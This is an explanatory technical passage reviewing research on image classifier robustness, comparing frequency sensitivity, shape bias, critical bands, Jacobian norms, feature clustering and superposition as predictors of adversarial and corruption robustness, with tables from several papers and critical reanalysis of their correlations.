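The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of striped wave patterns and computes the strength of each wave. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times its stripes repeat across the image. Low frequencies carry large, smooth features such as a bright sky, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur.

Changes of the same size can differ in frequency. In a row of four pixels, adding (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has frequency zero because every pixel changes by the same amount. Adding (0.1, 0.1, -0.1, -0.1) completes one cycle across the row, and adding (0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1) completes two, the maximum for four pixels. All three changes have an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2, so a perturbation budget based on either norm doesn't distinguish between them, but a network may be more sensitive to some than to others.

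Natural images have most of their energy (squared strength) at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it swamps the weak high frequencies first. Reducing contrast mainly changes low frequencies. If $m$ is the average brightness and the corruption keeps a share $c$ of the contrast, a pixel $x$ becomes $m + c(x-m)$, a change of $-(1-c)(x-m)$. This change is a faint negative of the image, so it has the same mix of frequencies. Fog also acts mainly on low frequencies.

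### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, introduced a way to measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency:

1. Build a wave image $U_{i,j}$ that contains only one frequency, scaled to an L2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply it by a chosen size $v$, then add it to each test image or subtract it at random, separately for each colour channel.
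3. Record the share of images that the network gets wrong.
4. Colour one cell of a grid by that error rate, with low frequencies in the middle, and repeat for every frequency.

The perturbed image is $X + rvU_{i,j}$, where $r$ is 1 or -1. The CIFAR-10 experiment used $v = 4$ and 1,000 test images. This $v$ is eight times the usual L2 attack budget, but less than the typical length of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 5.54.

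The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. A second test used random noise with an L2 norm of 8, limited to a band of frequencies. When the noise filled only the three-by-three block of lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained with those methods. The other two networks did far better on high-frequency noise.

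A heat map is closer to corruption accuracy than to ASR, because it averages over images and uses waves that don't depend on the network being tested. A network could withstand each wave on its own and still fail when an attacker combines hundreds of them.

### Six networks on CIFAR-10-C

Yin and colleagues then compared six networks on 15 corruptions. Two of the networks had a filter in front, one a low-pass filter that keeps only the lowest 15 by 15 of the 32 by 32 frequencies, and the other a high-pass filter that removes only the very lowest ones. A sixth network used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. The researchers had removed brightness and contrast changes from this mixture because the benchmark contains them.

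| Network | Clean | All 15 | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian blur | Pixelation | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 77.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 93.7% | 82.9% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 81.0% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 82.8% |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4% | 83.0% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 89.3% | 91.6% | 74.5% |
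| High-pass filter | 93.8% | 67.5% | 88.1% | 78.1% | 64.5% | 62.3% | 53.7% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 86.1% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 88.4% | 70.7% | 78.3% |

For each corruption, they also computed the share of its energy at high frequencies. The higher this share, the more Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter helped. When the share was low, all three did harm. The filter is the most direct evidence because it changes only which frequencies reach the network. It helped more with blur than with shot noise, probably because blur mostly alters frequencies that the filter discards, while noise also alters the ones it keeps.

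On ImageNet, a high-pass filter improved accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. Gaussian augmentation has the opposite effect, raising accuracy on noise and lowering it on fog and contrast.

AutoAugment doesn't fit either pattern. A network trained with it was more accurate than the ordinary network on every corruption except pixelation, so a network can become more robust at one end of the frequency spectrum without becoming less robust at the other. Yin and colleagues attribute these gains to the variety of AutoAugment's transformations.

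Whether adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10-C depends on how the results are averaged. The adversarially trained network has better average accuracy than the ordinary one but a worse mean Corruption Error, at 108 against 100. The baseline here is the ordinary network instead of AlexNet. Because the ordinary network rarely fails on brightness and fog, those corruptions count heavily. On brightness, adversarial training raised the error from 5.1% to 13.0%, which gives a Corruption Error of 255.

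### Noise that imitates fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise in which each frequency component has the same typical strength as in the benchmark's fog.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
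| Fog-noise training | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, by up to 28 points, even though the network's heat map improved at low frequencies. The heat map correctly measured how the network handles random low-frequency waves, but that didn't predict its accuracy on fog, which isn't a wave of this kind.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy, but can't do the same with low frequencies because they contain so much of the information in natural images. Another likely reason is that a frequency spectrum shows how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Fog noise darkens an area as often as it brightens it, whereas fog brightens the scene and reduces its contrast.

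### Setting the preference directly

Adversarial training does much more than shift a network towards low frequencies, so the network's failures in fog could have another cause. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) changed the frequency preference without any attack or noise. The method measures how strongly a network's loss responds to each frequency, then penalizes responses to unwanted frequencies during training.

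The networks were ResNet-50s trained on 25 ImageNet classes and tested on 12 corruptions at severity 2. In the table, "low-frequency" is the version with the stronger penalty, and "all-frequency" rewards a network for spreading its sensitivity evenly. The averages come from the paper's results for each corruption.

| Training | Clean | Four blurs | Fog | Contrast | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
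| Ordinary | 84.6% | 67.3% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 63.4% |
| Low-frequency | 83.8% | 75.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 68.5% |
| All-frequency | 88.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 70.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 53.4% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 56.0% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 64.3% | 13.7% | 18.5% | 57.5% |

The low-frequency network did slightly better than the ordinary one on fog and contrast, while the adversarially trained one collapsed on both. Both are most sensitive to low frequencies. A low-frequency preference therefore isn't enough to cause the collapse. (The gain on fog is fragile, though. With a weaker penalty, the low-frequency network got 43.5%, just below ordinary training.)

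A simpler cause may be that these training methods teach a network to ignore small differences in brightness. If an object differs from its background by 20/255 and a corruption keeps 40% of the contrast, the difference shrinks to 8/255, the size of change that the usual CIFAR-10 adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. The same reasoning would cover Gaussian noise and fog noise, since both can hide faint differences. This is a conjecture, but it explains more of the results than frequency does.

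The penalty experiments also show that adversarial perturbations are not always high-frequency, although people often describe them that way and several failed defences, such as JPEG compression, tried to remove them by discarding fine detail. Yin and colleagues found relatively strong high frequencies in attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but attacks on an adversarially trained one were concentrated at low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the perturbations follow whatever frequencies the network is sensitive to. Ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to middle ones on ImageNet, and to low ones on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The direction of a gradient attack depends on the network's sensitivity, so moving that sensitivity to another frequency band also moves the attack.

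### Shape against texture

Networks may also fail because they rely on surface texture instead of shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 labeled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Shape bias is usually the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a network answers by shape for 150 images, by texture for 450 and wrongly for the rest, its shape bias is 0.25. People score about 0.96.

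Geirhos and Michaelis also trained the same type of network on Stylized-ImageNet, in which a program repaints each photograph in the style of a painting. Texture then does little to predict the class, so the network learned to rely on shape. It became more robust to corruptions, which Geirhos and Michaelis attributed to the shape bias.

But repainting also makes the training images much more varied, which could improve robustness by itself. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects using edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding new styles.

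They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. One network was trained only on photographs. Each of the others was trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% clean accuracy, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results.

| Training images besides photographs | Shape answers out of 100 | Texture answers out of 100 | Corruption accuracy |
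|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 11 to 46 and lowered corruption accuracy by almost three points. The network with the best corruption accuracy had the second-lowest number of shape answers. Across the six networks, Spearman's rank correlation between shape answers and corruption accuracy is -0.14. The four networks trained on stylized images were the most robust, regardless of their shape bias.

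Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong form of data augmentation, with shape bias as a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

They also found that ordinary networks already contain useful features but give them little weight. They took a network trained on photographs, froze all its filters, and retrained only the scaling and shifting numbers in its normalization layers on one corruption at a time. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur and from 66.6% to 81.0% on frost. The filters didn't need to change for these gains, though the scores wouldn't be a fair benchmark result because the network trained on the same corruption it was tested on. Retraining the same numbers on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

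The edge-map experiment is strong evidence that shape bias alone doesn't improve corruption accuracy. It leaves open whether shape bias helps against attacks.

### The critical band

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used a method from research on hearing and sight to find which frequencies an observer needs to recognize an object. They added noise to one frequency band at a time. If noise in a band prevents recognition, the observer relies on that band.

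The researchers used grey ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, at 20% of normal contrast. They added noise in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest), at four strengths. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to these seven thresholds. The curve's width is the observer's bandwidth, the frequency at its peak is the centre frequency, and its height gives the peak noise sensitivity.

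Fourteen people had an average bandwidth of 1.0 octave, while the bandwidths of the 76 networks ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Networks are therefore vulnerable to coarse and fine noise that people hardly notice.

Networks with narrower bands had a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias between networks, and all three properties together explained 51%. Across all networks, only peak noise sensitivity was significantly related to accuracy under attack. Among adversarially trained networks, the three properties explained 66% of the variance in this accuracy, but those with wider bands were *more* robust. Adversarial training made the networks' bandwidth less like people's, although Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust.

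The 66% is weaker evidence than it seems. The adversarially trained networks were ten versions of one ResNet-50, trained with budgets from 0 to 5. With ten points and three predictors, a linear fit explains a third of the variance on average even if the predictors are pure noise. Training with a larger budget also raises both bandwidth and accuracy under attack, so the correlation doesn't show that one affects the other.

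Their attack was also very strong for ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, more than six times RobustBench's 4/255. It left most networks without adversarial training with almost no accuracy, which Subramanian and colleagues note may be why these networks show no trend. There were only about 31 images for each combination of band and strength, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

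### Forty-eight versions of one network

Comparing different architectures is also difficult because architecture can affect both a network's preferences and its robustness. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) avoided this problem by testing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. Fifteen come from an adversarial training series, including one with a perturbation budget of zero. The others include networks trained with data augmentation, stylized images, contrastive learning (initially without labels) and modern training recipes.

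They measured six properties of each network, three of which describe its critical band:

- Shape bias comes from the cue-conflict images.
- Low-frequency bias is accuracy on images that keep only the lowest frequencies, divided by clean accuracy and averaged over four filters that keep 10% to 40% of the spectrum.
- High-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass filters.
- The critical band has the same three properties as before, but they used all 50,000 validation images for every noise condition and all 1,000 classes. They also divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on low-contrast images without noise, because adversarially trained networks do poorly at low contrast even before any noise.

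The benchmarks fall into four categories. "In distribution" means ordinary ImageNet photographs, and "concepts" means sketches, paintings and stylized images. "Robustness" averages results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify. "Adversarial robustness" is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the budget RobustBench uses. For each pair, the researchers computed Spearman's correlation and ran a permutation test, shuffling one list many times and counting how often the shuffled lists gave a correlation at least as strong. They accepted a result if this happened in less than 5% of shuffles.

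PGD accuracy was uncorrelated with most other benchmarks, although those were mostly correlated with one another. None of the preferences predicted performance on every benchmark. Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias was meaningfully correlated only with adversarial robustness. High-frequency bias was negatively correlated with adversarial robustness and positively correlated with the other three categories, so it predicts adversarial robustness and robustness to corruption in opposite directions.

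Nearly invisible detail carries information, which may explain why using it helps a network recognize damaged or drawn objects. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs without their low frequencies, and accuracy stayed above 50% on images that people could barely see. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that the benefit they found levels off after a small amount of high-frequency bias, and that networks may be exploiting accidental patterns in the dataset. Even the network with the strongest bias recognized only about 9% of images from high frequencies alone.

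### Why the overall correlation misleads

Gavrikov and Keuper list every network's scores in an appendix, so it is possible to compare ImageNet-C and PGD accuracy directly and to separate the adversarial training series from the rest. Their scores give these Spearman correlations:

| | All 48 | Adversarial series (15) | Others (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C accuracy and PGD accuracy | -0.2 | -0.3 | 0.7 |
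| Bandwidth and PGD accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | -0.3 |
| Bandwidth and ImageNet-C accuracy | -0.7 | -0.6 | -0.3 |

Among the 33 networks outside the series, those that handle corruptions better also tend to resist this attack better. The overall correlation doesn't show this because it includes the adversarially trained networks, which have high accuracy under attack but low accuracy on corruptions. The attack budget is tiny, though, and at 4/255 most of the 33 would probably have almost no accuracy left to compare.

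Bandwidth behaves similarly. Across all 48 networks, those with wider bands tend to be more accurate under attack and less accurate on corrupted inputs. Outside the adversarial series, a wider band correlates weakly with lower accuracy on both, but neither correlation is significant. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that a narrow band may be necessary for most kinds of generalization but not for adversarial robustness. They found no correlation for centre frequency. Peak noise sensitivity was close to its upper limit for most networks, so they doubt that it is a useful measure. Even bandwidth is a coarse measure, because the test uses only a few noise strengths, and over a dozen networks had a bandwidth of exactly 4.74 octaves.

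### Shape bias in the adversarial series

Shape bias was strongly and negatively correlated with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Outside the adversarial series, its only significant correlation was with the concept benchmarks, which agrees with the edge-map experiment. Individual networks make the point clearly:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet-C accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 41.1% | 18.4% |
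| Stylized images only | 0.81 | 39.8% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.72 | 28.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 59.5% | 40.4% |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 50.0% | 39.9% |

The network trained only on stylized images has the highest shape bias of the 48 and the lowest accuracy under attack. The modern recipe has a lower shape bias than ordinary training but does better on both measures. So shape bias by itself does not protect against corruptions or attacks.

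Within the adversarial series, Gavrikov and Keuper found a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Accuracy under attack was highest at a shape bias of about 0.5, and they suggest that a balance of shape and texture works best. Part of the series shows where the curve comes from:

| L2 training budget | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | PGD accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
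| 0 | 0.21 | 75.8% | 40.9% | 18.9% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 74.8% | 41.9% | 53.8% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 70.4% | 38.8% | 64.4% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 62.8% | 34.6% | 59.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 56.1% | 30.7% | 53.6% | 4% |

ASR, calculated here from clean and PGD accuracy, keeps falling as shape bias rises, with a correlation of -0.98 across all 15 networks in the series. Accuracy under attack drops at the larger budgets only because clean accuracy falls and there are hardly any successful attacks left to prevent. The ASR results don't suggest that a balance of shape and texture is best.

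In this part of the series, each network keeps between 54% and 56% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, while shape bias more than triples across the networks. Shape bias here predicts ASR almost perfectly but hardly predicts how much accuracy a network keeps on corrupted images. A larger training budget both raises shape bias and lowers ASR, so their correlation doesn't mean that shape bias stops attacks. The network trained on stylized images shows that shape bias can rise without ASR falling.

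### How far the correlations can be trusted

A correlation with the "robustness" category is not quite the same as a correlation with corruption accuracy, because the category includes ImageNet-A, which can change the ranking. The modern recipe scores 16.7% on ImageNet-A, and the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scores 3.9%. The modern recipe therefore has a slightly higher average over the category's three benchmarks, 38.8% compared with 38.2%, although its ImageNet-C accuracy is more than nine points lower.

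Six properties, four categories and three groupings of the networks make 72 correlations, so one would expect three or four to pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. The strong correlations would also pass a stricter threshold, but some of the moderate ones might not.

Gavrikov and Keuper point out that their adversarially trained networks are very similar because they share every training setting except the attack. The 15 networks form two series, one for each norm, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent cases would. Testing networks trained with different amounts of data and different schedules could show whether a low-frequency preference or a wide critical band accompanies adversarial robustness in general or only when this training method produces it.

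## Do gradients and internal features predict both measures?

Frequency and shape preferences describe which parts of an image a network responds to. Researchers have also looked for predictors inside the network, in how steeply its scores change with the input and how its later layers arrange the features they extract. A quantity that predicted both attack success rate (ASR) and corruption accuracy would save a lot of testing, because researchers can usually compute such quantities from clean images alone.

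### The Jacobian

A classifier with $C$ classes and $D$ input values has $C \times D$ slopes, which give the rate at which each score changes with each pixel value. Together they form the input-output Jacobian $J$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J\delta.$$

This is a first-order approximation, because it treats the slopes as constant between $x$ and $x+\delta$. The Frobenius norm condenses the whole table into one number,

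$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{c,d} J_{c,d}^2}.$$

To first order, a perturbation of L2 length $\varepsilon$ changes the scores by at most $\varepsilon\|J\|_F$. The four-pixel classifier from earlier has only one score, so this norm is the length of its weight vector.

The norm also describes the average case, since Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the scores by a vector whose mean squared length is $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. The worst L2 perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes them by $\varepsilon$ times the largest singular value of $J$, which lies between $\|J\|_F/\sqrt{10}$ and $\|J\|_F$ when there are ten classes. A small Jacobian should therefore help against both weak noise and weak attacks.

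But the norm ignores how far the correct class is ahead. The distance to the nearest error is roughly the correct class's lead divided by the slope of that lead. Multiplying all the scores by 20, as in the gradient-masking example, makes the norm 20 times larger but leaves this distance unchanged. Comparing norms alone therefore makes most sense for networks trained the same way.

The slopes also change as the image changes. The Hessian of the loss contains its second derivatives, and the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. If the loss has slope $g$ and curvature $\lambda$ along some direction, moving a distance $t$ raises it by about $gt + \frac{1}{2}\lambda t^2$. With $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the slope term is 0.01 and the curvature term is 0.0005 at $t = 0.01$, but they are 0.5 and 1.25 at $t = 0.5$. A network with a small slope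 can therefore still be vulnerable to larger perturbations if the curvature is high. The Hessian is also local, so the curvature may be quite different further from the image.

### 6,466 architectures with the same training

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested both quantities on NAS-Bench-201, a complete set of small image classifiers that other researchers had built to study automated network design. Each network repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, passing the signal on unchanged, or dropping it. That gives 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. All the networks were trained the same way, with only random flips and crops as augmentation, so differences in robustness come from the architecture and some luck in training.

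Jung and colleagues attacked every network with FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack, at L-infinity budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. They also measured accuracy on each of the 75 test sets in CIFAR-10-C. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation between these accuracies and the Jacobian norm, and did the same for the largest Hessian eigenvalue. (They describe the Hessian with respect to the image but computed it with a tool for studying the loss surface during training, so it isn't entirely clear that the values are curvatures in input space.)

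The Jacobian norm ranked the networks well under FGSM, and under the other attacks at small budgets. It didn't rank them well under the other attacks at larger budgets, especially with APGD. The Hessian eigenvalue behaved similarly.

The first-order argument predicts this, but accuracies near zero could also explain it. None of these networks had adversarial training, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail on practically every image at 8/255. Once almost all of the networks have close to zero accuracy under attack, they differ too little to rank meaningfully. APGD is the strongest of the four attacks, so it should bring accuracy to zero first. FGSM doesn't help separate the two explanations, because it is a weak attack and uses only the slope at the clean image.

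The good correlations at small budgets are also hard to interpret. An attack at 0.1/255 breaks few images, so accuracy under attack is close to clean accuracy. At that budget, a quantity that predicts only clean accuracy would appear to predict robustness. Correlating the Jacobian norm with ASR instead of accuracy under attack would remove much of this effect.

Jung and colleagues also calculated the correlations for corruptions, but they discuss the two quantities only for attacks. There is some reason to expect a looser relation for corruptions, because they move images farther, and slopes at the clean image may not predict much about the network's behavior at distant points. An attack of 1/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 0.22, while Kireev and colleagues measured larger distances for corruptions, some many times larger.

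There may be no single ranking for the Jacobian to predict, because the architecture rankings for different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated at severity 3. If accuracy in fog and accuracy under impulse noise put the networks in unrelated orders, a number that matches one order can't match the other. Average accuracy over all corruptions is easier to predict because it rises almost linearly with clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack follows clean accuracy less closely. The rankings for individual corruptions can be mostly uncorrelated despite the near-linear trend in the average, probably because many networks have nearly the same clean accuracy and a rank correlation counts close pairs as much as distant ones.

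The rankings under attack aren't stable across datasets either. Jung and colleagues compared the same architectures trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. Accuracies under FGSM were positively correlated between datasets, but for the other attacks the correlation was close to zero or negative. So being hard to attack doesn't seem to be a fixed property of an architecture.

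### Selecting architectures for accuracy under attack

The collection also allows a kind of intervention. Jung and colleagues ran four search methods that pick an architecture after looking at no more than 300 of them. Each method searched once for high clean accuracy and once for high accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. These are the results for local search, averaged over 100 runs, with ASR and retention calculated from them:

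| Searched for | Clean | APGD, 1/255 | ASR | CIFAR-10-C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.7% | 18.7% | 80% | 56.9% | 60% |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.9% | 23.2% | 75% | 56.6% | 60% |

Searching for high FGSM accuracy raised accuracy under APGD by 4.4 points and lowered corruption accuracy by 0.3 points, a drop no larger than expected from the lower clean accuracy. The other three search methods gave the same pattern. Jung and colleagues conclude that robustness to all four attacks improved, but this overstates the result for Square Attack, under which accuracy rose slightly for two search methods and fell slightly for the other two.

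Jung and colleagues also took the architecture with the best clean accuracy and changed one operation at a time. Every change lowered both clean and corruption accuracy, but some raised accuracy under attack. For example, replacing one 3×3 convolution with average pooling made the network harder to attack even though it had fewer parameters.

Some design choices are associated with better results on both measures. Among the 408 architectures with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%, although all have the same number of parameters. Most of the 20 best under attack had the two convolutions one after the other, as did most of the 20 best on corrupted inputs. Jung and colleagues call this a first observation. An architecture can therefore improve both measures, but choosing one for its resistance to attack won't necessarily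 improve accuracy on corrupted inputs.

### Clusters in the last layer

A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, before computing its final scores. In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network is more robust when the feature vectors of each class form a clear group. They took 12 ImageNet networks with ordinary training, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, and ran clustering algorithms on their feature vectors for clean test images, without using the labels.

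Their main score is purity. Each cluster counts as the class that is most common in it, and purity is the share of images that belong to their cluster's class. A cluster of seven dogs and three cats has a purity of 0.7. They clustered in two ways. K-means needs to know the number of clusters in advance, while multicut works from the distances between pairs of images and chooses the number itself. The final indicator multiplies the two purities and divides by clean accuracy:

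$$p = \frac{\text{purity}_{k\text{-means}} \times \text{purity}_{\text{multicut}}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Ho and colleagues measured robustness by retention, which for attacks equals 1 minus ASR. For the ImageNet-C corruptions, a straight-line fit on the indicator explained 87% of the variation in robustness between networks ($R^2$ = 0.87). At intermediate attack budgets, $R^2$ was 0.66 for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful perturbation by treating the decision boundary as flat, and 0.44 for FGSM. A simpler indicator, the overlap between distances within and between classes, had an $R^2$ of only 0.27 for corruptions.

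The indicator predicts both measures to some extent, and it predicts corruption results better. That difference is uncertain because it is based on only 12 networks. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations overlap, at about 0.6 to 0.96 for corruptions and 0.02 to 0.8 for FGSM. The corruption correlation of 0.87 may also be partly luck, because it is the highest that Ho and colleagues found among several combinations of clustering method and score.

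An algorithm can raise purity simply by making many small clusters, and purity would be 1 if every image had its own cluster. The smaller of the two transformers has a multicut purity of 91.9%, well above its clean accuracy of 74.5%, but its clustering accuracy is 33.0% when each class has to match a single cluster. Multicut apparently split the classes into many clusters.

Clean accuracy is the obvious alternative explanation. The networks range from 56.4% to 81.2% on clean images, and the better ones also keep more of their accuracy on corrupted images. In the scores that Ho and colleagues list, clean accuracy alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.71 for retention on ImageNet-C, so most of the 0.87 can be obtained without clustering.

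The clustering indicator still explains roughly two-thirds of the variance that clean accuracy leaves unexplained, since a fit on both has an $R^2$ of about 0.90. For example, the smaller transformer and DenseNet-121 have almost the same clean accuracy (74.5% and 74.6%), but the transformer has a higher indicator and keeps 63% of its accuracy on corrupted images, while DenseNet-121 keeps 55%. Only two of the 12 networks are transformers, so it is hard to tell whether the clusters or something else about transformers makes the difference.

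Ho and colleagues describe how the correlation for attacks depends on the budget. At very small budgets, the attack hardly affects any network, and at large ones, accuracy is very low for all of them, so the indicator can only predict differences between networks at intermediate budgets. The FGSM and DeepFool figures therefore depend on the chosen budget. The ImageNet-C figure isn't affected in this way, because corruption accuracy ranged from 20% to 58% across the networks.

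### Superposition

Many researchers now think that networks represent features, such as "has wheels" or "is striped", as directions in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so if the layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must partly overlap. This is called superposition. It works well as long as few features are active at once, but features with overlapping directions interfere with one another.

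Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this interference. Suppose a layer holds activations $a_i$ of features with directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1. Reading out feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i),$$

where the sum is the interference. If all the directions are at right angles, it is zero.

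For example, a layer might represent three classes in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, -0.71). The correct answer is the class with the most evidence in the input. With evidence of 0.4, 0.5 and 0, the layer represents the input as the point (0.4, 0.5), and the network correctly predicts the second class. If an attacker raises the evidence for the third class to 0.1, the point moves to (0.47, 0.43), and the network predicts the first class. The second class still has the most evidence, and the attacker didn't change the evidence for the first. In three dimensions, with a separate direction for each class, this attack wouldn't work.

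Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task like this one, with a narrow layer (a bottleneck) in the middle. They derived the best attack from the directions. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, each piece of evidence should change in proportion to how well its direction matches $\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction the network uses to read out a class. PGD's perturbations matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar arrangements, and the success rate on a second network rose from 5% to 98% as changes in the training data made the arrangements more alike.

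The amount of superposition strongly affected robustness to attack in these small networks. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In another experiment with two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 98.7% with two classes and 11.1% with eight. The number of classes can't be the only cause of this drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions still had 87.2% accuracy under attack. Low clean accuracy can't explain much of the drop either, since Stevinson and colleagues report clean accuracy over 95% for their models on this task.

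### A narrower bottleneck on CIFAR-10

It is less clear that superposition explains how often attacks succeed on real images. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions before the last layer of a vision transformer and trained each version on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They attacked each version with PGD at 2/255 and also tested it on CIFAR-10-C. The ASR and retention columns come from dividing their accuracies.

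| Dimensions | Clean | Under attack | ASR | CIFAR-10-C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% | 77.2% | 87% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% | 74.8% | 85% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% | 66.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% | 50.2% | 87% |

Corruption accuracy fell by 27 points along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence against the simpler explanation that a narrow bottleneck just makes a network weaker and more fragile in every way. They argue that both measures would then get worse together.

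But accuracy under attack started at 13.8%, so it couldn't have fallen by 27 points. This is a floor effect, where a measure near its minimum can't fall much further. If ASR had stayed the same, the narrowest network's lower clean accuracy would have reduced accuracy under attack by only about five points, to 8.9%. Compared with a 27-point drop, that change would still have looked small.

Dividing by clean accuracy removes most of the contrast between the measures. All four networks keep between 85% and 87% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, and ASR stays between 80% and 85%. The narrow bottleneck made the network less accurate overall, but neither measure shows that it made the remaining correct answers much more fragile.

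The floor is only part of the explanation, because ASR still had room to rise. ASR was slightly lower at two dimensions than at ten, even though the directions of different classes overlap about five times as much at two. One would expect the opposite if interference were the main reason these transformers are vulnerable. ASR was lower possibly because the narrowest network gets only the easier images right, and these may be further from an error. Testing at a smaller budget, where the widest network keeps perhaps half of its accuracy, would show more clearly whether superposition has an effect.

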